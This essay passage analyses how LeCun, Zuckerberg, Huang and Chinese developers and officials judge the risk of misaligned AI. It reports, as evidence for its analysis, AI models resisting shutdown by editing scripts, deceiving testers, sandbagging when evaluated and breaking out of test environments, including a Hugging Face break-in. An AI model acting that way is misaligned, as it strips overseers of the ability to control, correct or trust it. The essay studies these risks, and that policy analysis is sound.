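In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says he wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts this with fine-tuning, the extra training that makes LLMs behave. He therefore puts little trust in the belief that ordinary training is enough, which is a common reason for dismissing misalignment risk.

His alternative starts with a world model, a program that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The system is given an objective and searches for a series of actions that the world model predicts will achieve it. Guardrails are extra conditions that every acceptable plan has to meet. One simple way to write this is:

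minimize C(s_T), subject to g(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step, where s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time *t*, a_t is the action taken, and *f* is the world model. *C* measures how far the final state is from the objective, and *g* is above zero whenever a state breaks a guardrail. For the coffee robot, *C* would be zero once the person has the coffee, and *g* would be above zero if anyone was hurt or the off switch stopped working. The robot would reject any plan that disables the person, no matter how fast the plan was.

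In principle, guardrails have an advantage over fine-tuning because they apply to every plan, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw. Fine-tuning teaches a model from examples, and LeCun told Manyika that there is always a "long tail" of prompts that the examples miss. In Seoul, LeCun defended LLMs by arguing that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, but his point about the long tail implies that some dangerous answers would get through.

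A machine that searches for the best way to achieve a fixed objective is the kind Russell warned about. In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that correcting objectives is a familiar problem, which societies already handle with laws and education. Machines should be easier to correct than people, he said, because engineers can edit their objectives directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks, and later time spent in the app, after bad side effects appeared. Russell replied that this proved his point, because a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun called the episode unremarkable. Nobody can predict every effect of an objective, he said, so people must be able to update it.

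Both men described the same events accurately, but they disagree about whether people will always notice a bad objective in time to change it. Facebook could learn from its mistake because the mistake was reversible. At the end of the thread, Bengio warned that misaligned objectives do more damage as systems grow more powerful, which leaves less time to react.

Guardrails also depend on the world model because they can only check what it represents. AMI's models are designed to leave out details they cannot predict, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. This makes prediction feasible, but a rule against cutting power to a hospital is useless if the model does not track which cable supplies the hospital.

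LeCun expects future systems to estimate how reliable their own predictions are, which would help. But in the Manyika interview, he treats uncertainty as a reason to try an action and learn from the result, as babies do when they drop toys from a high chair. Russell would instead have a system leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting a system experiment in a simulator and making it cautious in a real factory, but someone would still have to decide which situations call for caution.

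The guardrails are also hard to write, because "don't hurt anyone" is not a formula, and LeCun accepts that part of the objective will have to be learned. He suggested in 2019 that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to spot fakes made by a second neural network. Bengio objected that learned discriminators tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed discriminator does not work. A planner that searches through enough plans may find some that the discriminator wrongly accepts. LeCun does not address this in his later comments in the thread.

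The progress of the past two years has neither confirmed nor refuted the guardrail design, because the systems behind that progress are mostly LLMs.

### Gradual progress and the comparison with jets

LeCun's most reassuring argument is that engineers will have time. In 2023 he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet, how to make one safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Turbojets later became extremely reliable. He added that AI will run in a data center with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". In Seoul he went further, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Digital Watch's *Steering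 the future of AI* summarizes another talk in which he called major harm extremely unlikely if engineers do their work properly.

LeCun's comparison of AI to jetliners and cars is strongest on how engineers learn from mistakes. He acknowledged in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and he expects mistakes with AI too. The known AI failures so far have grown gradually, from deleted tests to a break-in at another company, and people were able to investigate and respond each time.

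But jets differ from advanced AI in two ways. When a jet crashes, the damage is limited and investigators can study the wreckage, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to correct the design. A misaligned AI that could recognize a test might also behave better during it, which a faulty engine cannot do. Gradual progress helps only if early failures are similar enough to later ones for developers to learn from them.

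LeCun's argument also depends on builders being careful. In 2019 he said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. Bengio was less sure, and asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. By October 2026 LeCun was saying that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, leading companies can fail to put safeguards in place, and his confidence that builders will take obvious precautions now looks much less justified.

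### What AMI Labs has said about safety and release

AMI Labs has published little about safety. The company says on its website that it is building systems that are "controllable and safe" and that will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". It intends them for uses where reliability matters, including industrial control, robotics and healthcare. The company's *Official launch* (2026), which announced $1.03 billion in funding that March, repeats the phrase "controllable and safe". Neither page explains how the company writes its guardrails, what tests a model must pass before release, or what result would make it hold a model back.

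This silence is not evidence of carelessness, because AMI may not have any safety results to report yet. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* found that the company had published theoretical papers but no model parameters or demonstrations, and that its updates page contained only the launch note.

AMI's leaders have given different timelines for its releases. In January 2026 the chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected to have something usable in a product within about a year, according to FutureSearch. In March LeCun said the first models would come "quickly", and that AMI would work first with partners such as Toyota and Samsung. In July he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface is March 2028.

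AMI's choice of customers may subject it to some outside checks. Its first partner, the health-technology company Nabla, wants to use AMI's world models in healthcare systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify, according to Fortune (2025). Certification would require evidence that a product works safely in its intended use, but that evidence would not necessarily show what a more general version of the system might do elsewhere.

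If AMI releases a complete system for anyone to download and modify, other people can delete its guardrails and edit its objective. LeCun believes AI will be easy to control because engineers can edit that objective directly. AMI promises open publications and open source, and LeCun told Manyika that secrecy slows research down, although he accepted that safety could justify a higher bar for publishing.

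## Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang on markets as the source of safety

LeCun expects companies to take obvious precautions with powerful AI. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the heads of two far larger companies, gave a commercial reason to expect the same. They argued that companies lose customers and face lawsuits if their AI is unsafe. Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp and used to employ LeCun. Huang ran Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large AI models, until Nvidia announced his resignation that November. Both were responding to other AI leaders who wanted the industry to slow down, above all Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

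### The case against a slowdown

In a post on X on September 15, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", which gives AI labs "a strong natural incentive" to align their models. He expects any lab that neglects alignment to fall behind, and he thinks liability for harm gives labs a further reason to be careful. As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its new agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its competitors to do anything similar. Muse can send emails, book travel and sell a car for its user, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). Zuckerberg also recommended independent evaluators, and said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than racing toward AI that improves itself.

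A month earlier, Zuckerberg had written in *The Future is for Everyone* that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. Such a balance would protect people from a company or government that monopolizes AI. It would do much less about a fault that most agents share, because distributing the agents widely would spread the fault too.

Huang dismissed catastrophe more bluntly. He told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). That figure applies only to 2030, but in July he had called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" without giving a date, in an interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). At another event in September, he said that the 10% chance of extinction that some scientists cite was made up, according to Huxiu's Chinese account, *Jensen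 Huang's Latest All-In Live Conversation* (2026). He is right that nobody has the data to calculate that figure, but the same is true of his own 0%.

Huang's advice to AI companies was much more cautious. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that companies should not ship products that aren't ready, and that if labs cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He also supported outside safety auditors. At a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post, he said that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

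### Heavy testing without fear of extinction

Huang told Klein that Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort verifying that its designs work as intended and 20% on the design itself. He estimated that most AI labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects that balance to reverse, and Dina reports that he thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

Suppose a lab uses 80% of its computing power for capability work and 20% for evaluation. If it expanded evaluation tenfold and left capability work unchanged, it would need 2.8 times as much computing power, and evaluation would use about 71% of it. If its budget were fixed, raising evaluation to 80% would mean cutting capability work by three-quarters. Huang opposes a slowdown, but a lab that followed his advice without buying more chips would slow down a great deal.

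His position is consistent, because a leader who dismisses extinction can still lose a lot of money on a faulty product. In the first section's illustrative model, a builder who sees a 5% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe spends about $640 million on safety. A builder who sees no chance of catastrophe but a 50% chance of a $10 billion product failure spends the same amount, because the expected loss is the same. So a leader's estimate of extinction risk may be a poor guide to how much the company tests, though it is probably a better guide to what the company tests for. The builder worried about catastrophe would look for models that evade their overseers, while the other would look for faults that drive customers away.

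Nvidia's habits may also be hard to transfer to AI agents. Chip engineers check a design against a written specification, and nobody has written a complete specification of good behavior for an AI agent. Huang described alignment to Klein as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. Like LeCun's guardrails, this works only if someone can specify the limits in advance.

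Huang does accept that goals can go wrong. In Leng Mou's Chinese account, *Jensen Huang's Latest Interview* (2026), Huang explains that an agent works toward whatever earns its reward, and that if the goal is incomplete, it will naturally look for the most direct route. Stuart Russell's coffee robot has the same fault. Huang also insists that AI has no willpower, but the robot's fault doesn't depend on willpower. His real disagreement with people who warn of catastrophe is over whether engineers can always find and fix such faults in time.

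### Faults that customers notice and faults they don't

Zuckerberg's argument works when customers notice a fault and can leave because of it. A company then compares the cost of a repair with the revenue it would lose without one. Suppose a group of customers brings in $1 billion, a repair costs $50 million, and a fifth of the customers who notice the fault would leave. If 90% notice it, the company expects to lose $180 million without the repair, so it makes the repair. If only 5% notice it, the company expects to lose $10 million and has no commercial reason to fix the fault.

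Muse has had faults that are easy to notice. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described internal posts in which Meta employees complained that Muse had messaged them about orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. Anyone who gets such a message can see that something is wrong and delete the app, so Meta has a strong reason to fix the problem.

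Customers don't punish a fault they enjoy. Klein told Huang about a study in which students who used AI did better homework in less time but scored lower on exams. A student choosing between two AI tutors might well prefer the one that gives them the answers. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on what the tutor's maker intended, but the tutor could win customers either way.

Users may not notice other faults. One Meta employee learned that Muse could see her messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, only because it reminded her to answer her sister. Without the reminder, she would not have known to complain. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Users can also notice a fault without being able to tell how serious it is. Another employee's Muse added two bank balances to its usual report on fishing weather. He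 could see that they weren't his, but he couldn't tell whether Muse had invented them or leaked them from someone else's account. Relying on users to notice faults is even less effective with a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

People who don't use a product can't respond to harm from it by cancelling a subscription. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse may expose the private data of people who have never used it, because Meta's 3.9 billion users could give it information to remember about their friends, family and contacts. Zuckerberg's point about liability is meant for cases like this, and liability does help. But someone who wants to sue must first discover the harm and trace it to Muse, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

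The market argument is weakest for systems that no customer has bought. When Huang said that companies should not ship products they cannot align, Klein pointed out that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped during testing, before release. Huang answered that the lab should find the root cause and improve its procedures, and that he would close Nvidia if it lost control of its technology. Neither response depends on pressure from customers. A company may lose business if a break-in becomes public, but only after the harm has occurred.

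Huang thinks existing laws are enough, and he compares AI companies to a carmaker that can choose not to sell an unsafe car. Dina reports that more than 1,300 lab employees disagreed in an open letter, arguing that competition makes it very hard for any one lab to slow down alone. Huang replied that nobody is forcing the labs to ship untested products. That is a fair answer about products, but a lab under pressure can also run risky experiments, which benefit it before it ships anything.

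Muse offers mixed evidence for the market argument. Meta delayed it, as the argument predicts, but then launched it despite internal concerns about how it handled personal data, according to Reuters. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the November complaints, Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents. That could be true, since people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times and the known cases are a handful of posts by staff. But the downloads do not show that customers tolerate such faults, because few customers can have known about the posts.

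### Telling belief from interest

Both men had a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, notes that Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors and that a general slowdown could hinder that. Huang's company, Nvidia, sold chips to all of these companies. In October he said the leading AI labs accounted for 25–30% of demand for computing power, according to Lishi's Chinese article, *What Key Information Did Jensen Huang Reveal?* (2026). He cited this to show that Nvidia could do without them, but they would still be a lot of business to lose.

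A motive to say something does not prove insincerity, but it makes the statement weak evidence of belief. Suppose an executive is equally likely to believe that AI is safe or to be secretly worried. If a believer would call the danger nonsense 90% of the time, and a secret worrier would do so 60% of the time because it helps sales, hearing the executive say it raises the chance that they believe it from 50% to only 60%. A statement that hurts sales is stronger evidence. If believers would make it 30% of the time and others 3% of the time, it raises the chance of belief from 50% to 91%.

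What people said when their interests were different can be better evidence. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an article from around the end of 2024, collected many such statements.

| Leader | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. 2024: nothing that the field will work on in the next year comes close to an existential risk | AI's challenges are serious, but the talk of doom is surprising |
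| Jensen Huang | 2023: AI is "no different than how microwaves work" | The end of humanity is "complete nonsense" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. 2023: "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | The US should regulate AI and make a pact with China |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2024: a long essay on how well AI could turn out, written partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer" | The industry should slow down and accept independent evaluators |

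Zuckerberg's record suggests that he is sincere, because he was dismissing the danger ten years before Muse became central to Meta's plans for AI revenue. Huang's record is less useful as evidence of sincerity, because Nvidia was already profiting from the AI boom in 2023. He has also been inconsistent. He told a New Yorker writer that he had never once worried about AI, but the same profile quotes him telling an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. His advice in September 2026 was also more cautious than his remarks in July. In Pogue (2026), *Jensen Huang is a Family Man*, his biographer, Stephen Witt, quotes a friend's explanation that Huang thinks out loud and isn't trying to stay on message. If so, his contradictions are a sign of sincerity, though a friend is likely to explain them favorably.

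Executives' private remarks can reveal motives and beliefs that their public statements leave out. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Obsolete cites, Zuckerberg arranged to meet Elon Musk in 2014 because he wanted to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. He did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He was clearly concerned about regulation, but that doesn't show he was hiding any fear of AI, since a sincere skeptic would also want to stop a false alarm. The Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly accepted in private that AI could kill everyone, and dismissed efforts to prevent this as "sentimental nonsense". Someone who heard only that Page opposed such efforts might wrongly take him for a skeptic.

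What leaders are willing to sacrifice is usually better evidence of their beliefs than what they say, but only if someone with the opposite belief would have acted differently. The Muse delay set Meta back several months in a race it was losing. It shows that Zuckerberg cares about security, but a leader who secretly feared extinction would have delayed a leaky agent too. The delay is also weaker evidence about Meta than its routine safety practice is. Huang has given up very little so far. His promise to close Nvidia requires nothing of him unless the company loses control of its technology, which he does not expect. Outside audits would mainly burden his customers, and a tenfold increase in evaluation would sell more chips, though his advice may still be good.

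Huang told CBS that people who warn of catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he added that he didn't know what their motives were. He also claimed to Klein that they want relief from antitrust and product liability laws that already apply to them. Antitrust law can stop competitors from agreeing to slow down together. Such an agreement would also protect whichever company is ahead, so the companies that warn of danger could gain from the remedy they propose.

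Obsolete replies that if fear of extinction served the big technology companies, more of their leaders would spread it, but most play it down. This is a good argument against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker defense of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more to gain from a joint slowdown than a chip supplier does.

The history of Altman's and Amodei's statements is stronger evidence that their warnings were sincere. Altman gave his starkest warning in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and became more cheerful as the company came closer to making a profit. Amodei's public tone also became more optimistic as Anthropic expanded. If they had been using fear mainly to sell, they would more likely have warned more as they had more to sell. The Obsolete article reports that an employee at one of the leading AI companies, who had discussed the subject privately with most of the people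 involved, said the concern was usually genuine. Altman's return to warnings is harder to interpret. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports his call for regulation and a compact with Beijing, which came after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face. He may have changed his mind or wanted to look responsible.

The warnings are also weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. A company that asks everyone to slow down gives up little, because its competitors would slow down too. Amodei has argued that companies use only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value today, so AI developers would still have plenty to sell during a freeze. A company that stopped alone would give up much more and be much more convincing, and Zuckerberg had a fair point when he wrote that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". But a leader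 who sincerely fears the race may also refuse to stop alone, if they expect less careful competitors to take the lead.

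## What Chinese AI developers and researchers believe

Some American AI leaders who refuse to stop alone worry about competitors in China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before an AI escapes human control, that it can't unless China slows down too, and that China won't. Whether China would slow down depends partly on what people there believe. According to Thompson, several AI experts insisted for a long time that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning its government and labs did not take human-level AI seriously.

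Chinese officials have written about loss of control in some detail, and senior scientists have warned about it. There is much less evidence about what ordinary researchers and the people who run Chinese AI companies believe.

### What researchers have said

Survey evidence on working AI scientists in China is scarce, and the clearest figures come from students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities (*Survey*, 2024). Eighty percent agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% took the opposite view. The optimistic students did not necessarily dismiss the risk, since someone who expects great benefits and a 5% chance of extinction could also agree.

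Another question in Corvino and Li's survey comes closer to measuring dismissal of risk. In response, 60.7% of students said safe AI would require cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7% expected AI to develop safely with or without it. The second figure is similar to the rough estimate for AI researchers worldwide, but that may be a coincidence. The students worried most about surveillance, so many of them may not have been thinking much about misalignment when they answered.

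The Chinese students surveyed ranked existential risk third among their worries, after surveillance and misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers ranked a powerful AI with the wrong goals seventh of eleven scenarios. The two lists differ too much to show that the students worry more than the researchers, but the students had clearly not ignored the subject. On LessWrong, Corvino and Li explained that they had translated many questions from Western surveys so that they could compare the answers directly. A commenter asked how comparable the results were, which is a fair question, because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing to the people answering it. The student survey also predates DeepSeek's success in January 2025, after which Beijing made AI a higher economic priority.

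Some senior scientists have been much more explicit about the risk. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) notes that Chinese academics have joined international safety initiatives, and links to the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, signed that statement. He and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio, Hinton and others that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

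People who sign international warnings are not a random sample of their profession, and their reasoning can be unclear. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows the public comments of three Chinese scientists over several years. It finds that they recognized the dangers and called for efforts to address them, but were sometimes vague on details. Lee thinks that the Chinese researchers who work on these risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries.

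Chinese researchers seem to be publishing more technical papers on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, counts these papers. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, put the average at nearly 15 a month. The count was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

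The number of papers almost quadrupled in two years. Some of the increase probably reflects the growth of AI research in general, and the count includes work on misuse, such as people using models to help make biological weapons. EconoTimes reports that the research groups are concentrated at universities, so the increase is better evidence about academics than about the companies that release models.

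### What companies have promised and tested

Chinese companies have signed several safety pledges. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul international safety commitments, Lee reports. That December, Chinese companies signed domestic commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. In 2026, 13 companies signed the alliance's commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

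China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the analyst Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. But a pledge is easy to sign, and a company may sign one to please the government or its customers. The risks a company tests for and how it responds to the results are better evidence of its concerns.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone furthest in specifying how to respond to the results of such tests. Its framework, developed with Concordia AI, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. The framework is based on what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, the principle that capability and safety should improve together, following a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other. A developer that followed this principle strictly would have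 to slow its capability work whenever safety fell behind, but no commercial developer is required to follow it.

Commercial developers have said less about their tests. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for the most serious risks but does not publish the results. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered other safety measures: a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents, and new limits on cyber offense in Moonshot AI's Kimi model.

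DeepSeek's work on reward hacking deals directly with misalignment, but it also improves the product, so DeepSeek could want it without fearing a loss of control. The limits on Kimi mainly address misuse.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defense. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can publish a corrected version and cannot make them install it. Fixing misalignment after release is therefore a much weaker plan for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on its developer's computers. This makes a staged release more important for open-weight models, because it gives the developer time to watch a small group of users before everyone else gets the model.

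Researchers sometimes reveal more than their companies do. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of a personal blog post that the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published in September 2026. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. He sees no point in holding back, because other companies' models would end his career anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

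Liu clearly does not think advanced AI is far off. He fears that a few companies will control the best AI while everyone else makes do with weak systems, and he singles out Anthropic as a company he would not trust with it. His remedy is to supply the most advanced AI cheaply and openly to everyone. Someone whose main fear was misalignment would have reason to hesitate over that. One engineer's blog post can't establish what DeepSeek's leaders think, but it shows how a developer can take AI very seriously and still worry about something other than misalignment.

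jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has a similar impression of the wider industry. He suggests that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect human-level AI but do not plan around artificial superintelligence (ASI). He reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea".

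These remarks fit his impression only loosely. Recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation of how superintelligence might arrive quickly, so a company that pursues it should at least have considered that possibility. Its leaders would be dismissing the risk if they think self-improvement will level off or that they can control it, but not if they only think that a competitor will do it anyway.

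### Loss of control in official documents

The Chinese state has described misalignment more plainly than most Chinese companies have. On September 14, 2026, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released an updated framework for managing AI risks. State institutes, research bodies and companies drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's Chinese notice, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). Companies therefore had some input, but outsiders cannot tell which companies wanted which passages.

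TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may break rules to complete a task. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities and refuse its users' instructions. The framework cites industry reports in which some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep running after a user told them to stop. Others noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores, an example that closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier.

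The committee thinks such behavior challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, as well as the validity of safety tests. It adds in the preface that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether it will advance beyond their ability to predict and control it. The committee's position is very far from the view that AI is only a tool, or that someone can always switch it off.

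In its framework, the committee names promoting innovation as its first priority and does not tell developers to slow down. It recommends "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can try new technology and make mistakes. It also calls for research on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, and one of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control. A company could cite the framework to justify either a faster release or more testing.

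The framework is guidance, not law. In Huaqiao Wang's Chinese interview, *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng argued that regulators can still use it as a yardstick and that companies following it will earn more trust from users. The point about trust resembles Zuckerberg's market argument and is similarly weak for faults that users cannot see. The guidance may also become firmer. When TC260 published the previous version in 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulation. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260 has since proposed eight standards for AI agents in a report that covers limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

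Readers who rely on translations can easily misjudge how much of this concerns misalignment, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. On the framework's cover, the committee translates it as "security" in its own name and as "safety" in the title. The committee lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the *anquan* risks of AI, though few English speakers would call those a safety problem. It uses *shikong*, the word for loss of control, just as broadly, both for agents that escape human direction and for a single malfunctioning robot in a group. A search for either word would therefore overstate how often Chinese officials discuss an AI that nobody can stop.

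Other official sources suggest that loss of control is a real concern but seldom the main one. AI Safety in China reports that in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk from AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. This is a mild version of the belief that dangerous AI is too far off to matter.

Lee argues that the Chinese debate is mainly about the trade-off between control and speed, where "control" means the Communist Party's command of information and social order. Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to provoke unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic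 technology. When Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington that month that AI must stay under human control, Lee asked whose control he meant.

The reaction to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, included both concerns. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that the agent could leak data or misread what its users wanted, faults that can include misalignment. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned in its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", that the agent could spread misinformation. The ministry was worried about how the agent might affect public opinion.

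jacquesthibs reports that in mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some Chinese readers interpret the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

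### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

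On the same day as that remark, TC260 released its framework, with its examples of models that deceive testers and resist shutdown, so the remark alone could mislead a reader into concluding that Beijing thinks the danger is invented. On September 15, a reporter asked Guo how China assesses the risks of AI. He answered that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

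Amodei's proposals help explain the hostile tone. He had also asked the US government to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Chinese official would have objected to that whether or not he believed in the risk. The remark about fear-mongering attacks the motives behind a warning without addressing whether the warning is correct, as does Huang's suggestion that people who warn of catastrophe have ulterior reasons.

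The two governments' later actions are slightly better evidence. At their summit in Washington that month, they agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, although neither agreed to slow down. After another meeting in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's official record gives few details, so it is unclear what the guardrails would cover.

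*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which is consistent with both the talks and the framework. LeCun also thinks people can govern powerful AI, but he relies on engineers to do it, while Beijing relies on the state. Whether the policymakers' view counts as dismissing misalignment risk depends on how hard they expect governing AI to be. The framework discusses deceptive models, which suggests that its drafters, at least, do not expect it to be easy.

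*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers will act on AI safety if they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. Chan compares it with climate change, which he says Beijing came to treat as a serious problem of its own after a turning point in the late 2000s. If he is right, American warnings paired with demands for restrictions on China may make Chinese officials less willing to discuss a danger they already recognize.

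### Why silence from companies is hard to interpret

Chinese companies publish little about loss of control. They may not believe in the risk, but there are at least three other explanations. One is that content rules take up much of their safety staff's time. The regulator reviews algorithms, requires security assessments and enforces rules on what models may say. Lee writes that a Chinese developer's most immediate constraint is usually the risk of breaking such rules, especially on politically sensitive subjects, because a violation can endanger the business. A safety team may therefore spend its time preventing forbidden answers even if its members privately worry about deceptive models.

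Another explanation is that speaking openly can be risky. China Media Project argues that the Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. Liu cut short a remark about communism because he feared the censors would not allow it. He still criticized the AI race, and Yao and Zhang have warned about loss of control, so the subject is not forbidden. A chief executive would take a much greater risk by calling the government's plan to spread AI through the economy reckless.

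Companies with less computing power may also have less to publish. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), four experts describe an industry that has to work around limits on its computing power. Thorough tests of an AI agent require many long runs on chips that the company could otherwise use for training or for serving customers. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek reportedly runs tests without publishing the results, and publishing existing results takes almost no extra resources.

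How much a company's silence reveals about whether it tests for loss of control depends on how often companies that test publish their results. Suppose 40% of companies test. If those companies publish 90% of the time, a company's silence lowers the chance that it tests from 40% to about 6%. If they publish only 20% of the time, silence lowers it to only about 35%. Nobody knows the real rates in China, but the second case is closer to what Lee describes. An index that grades companies on published evidence would score a silent company the same in both cases.

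These explanations make a company's silence weaker evidence of what it believes, but its models are no safer. A company whose safety staff spend all their time on content rules will miss a deceptive model just as surely as one whose leaders think deception is impossible.

### Whether Chinese developers care less about the risk

Some evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers care less. The think tank ranked loss of control fairly low, companies say little about it, and those who speak publicly often worry more about jobs, censorship or American dominance. The government also wants the use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which gives companies a strong reason to release products quickly.

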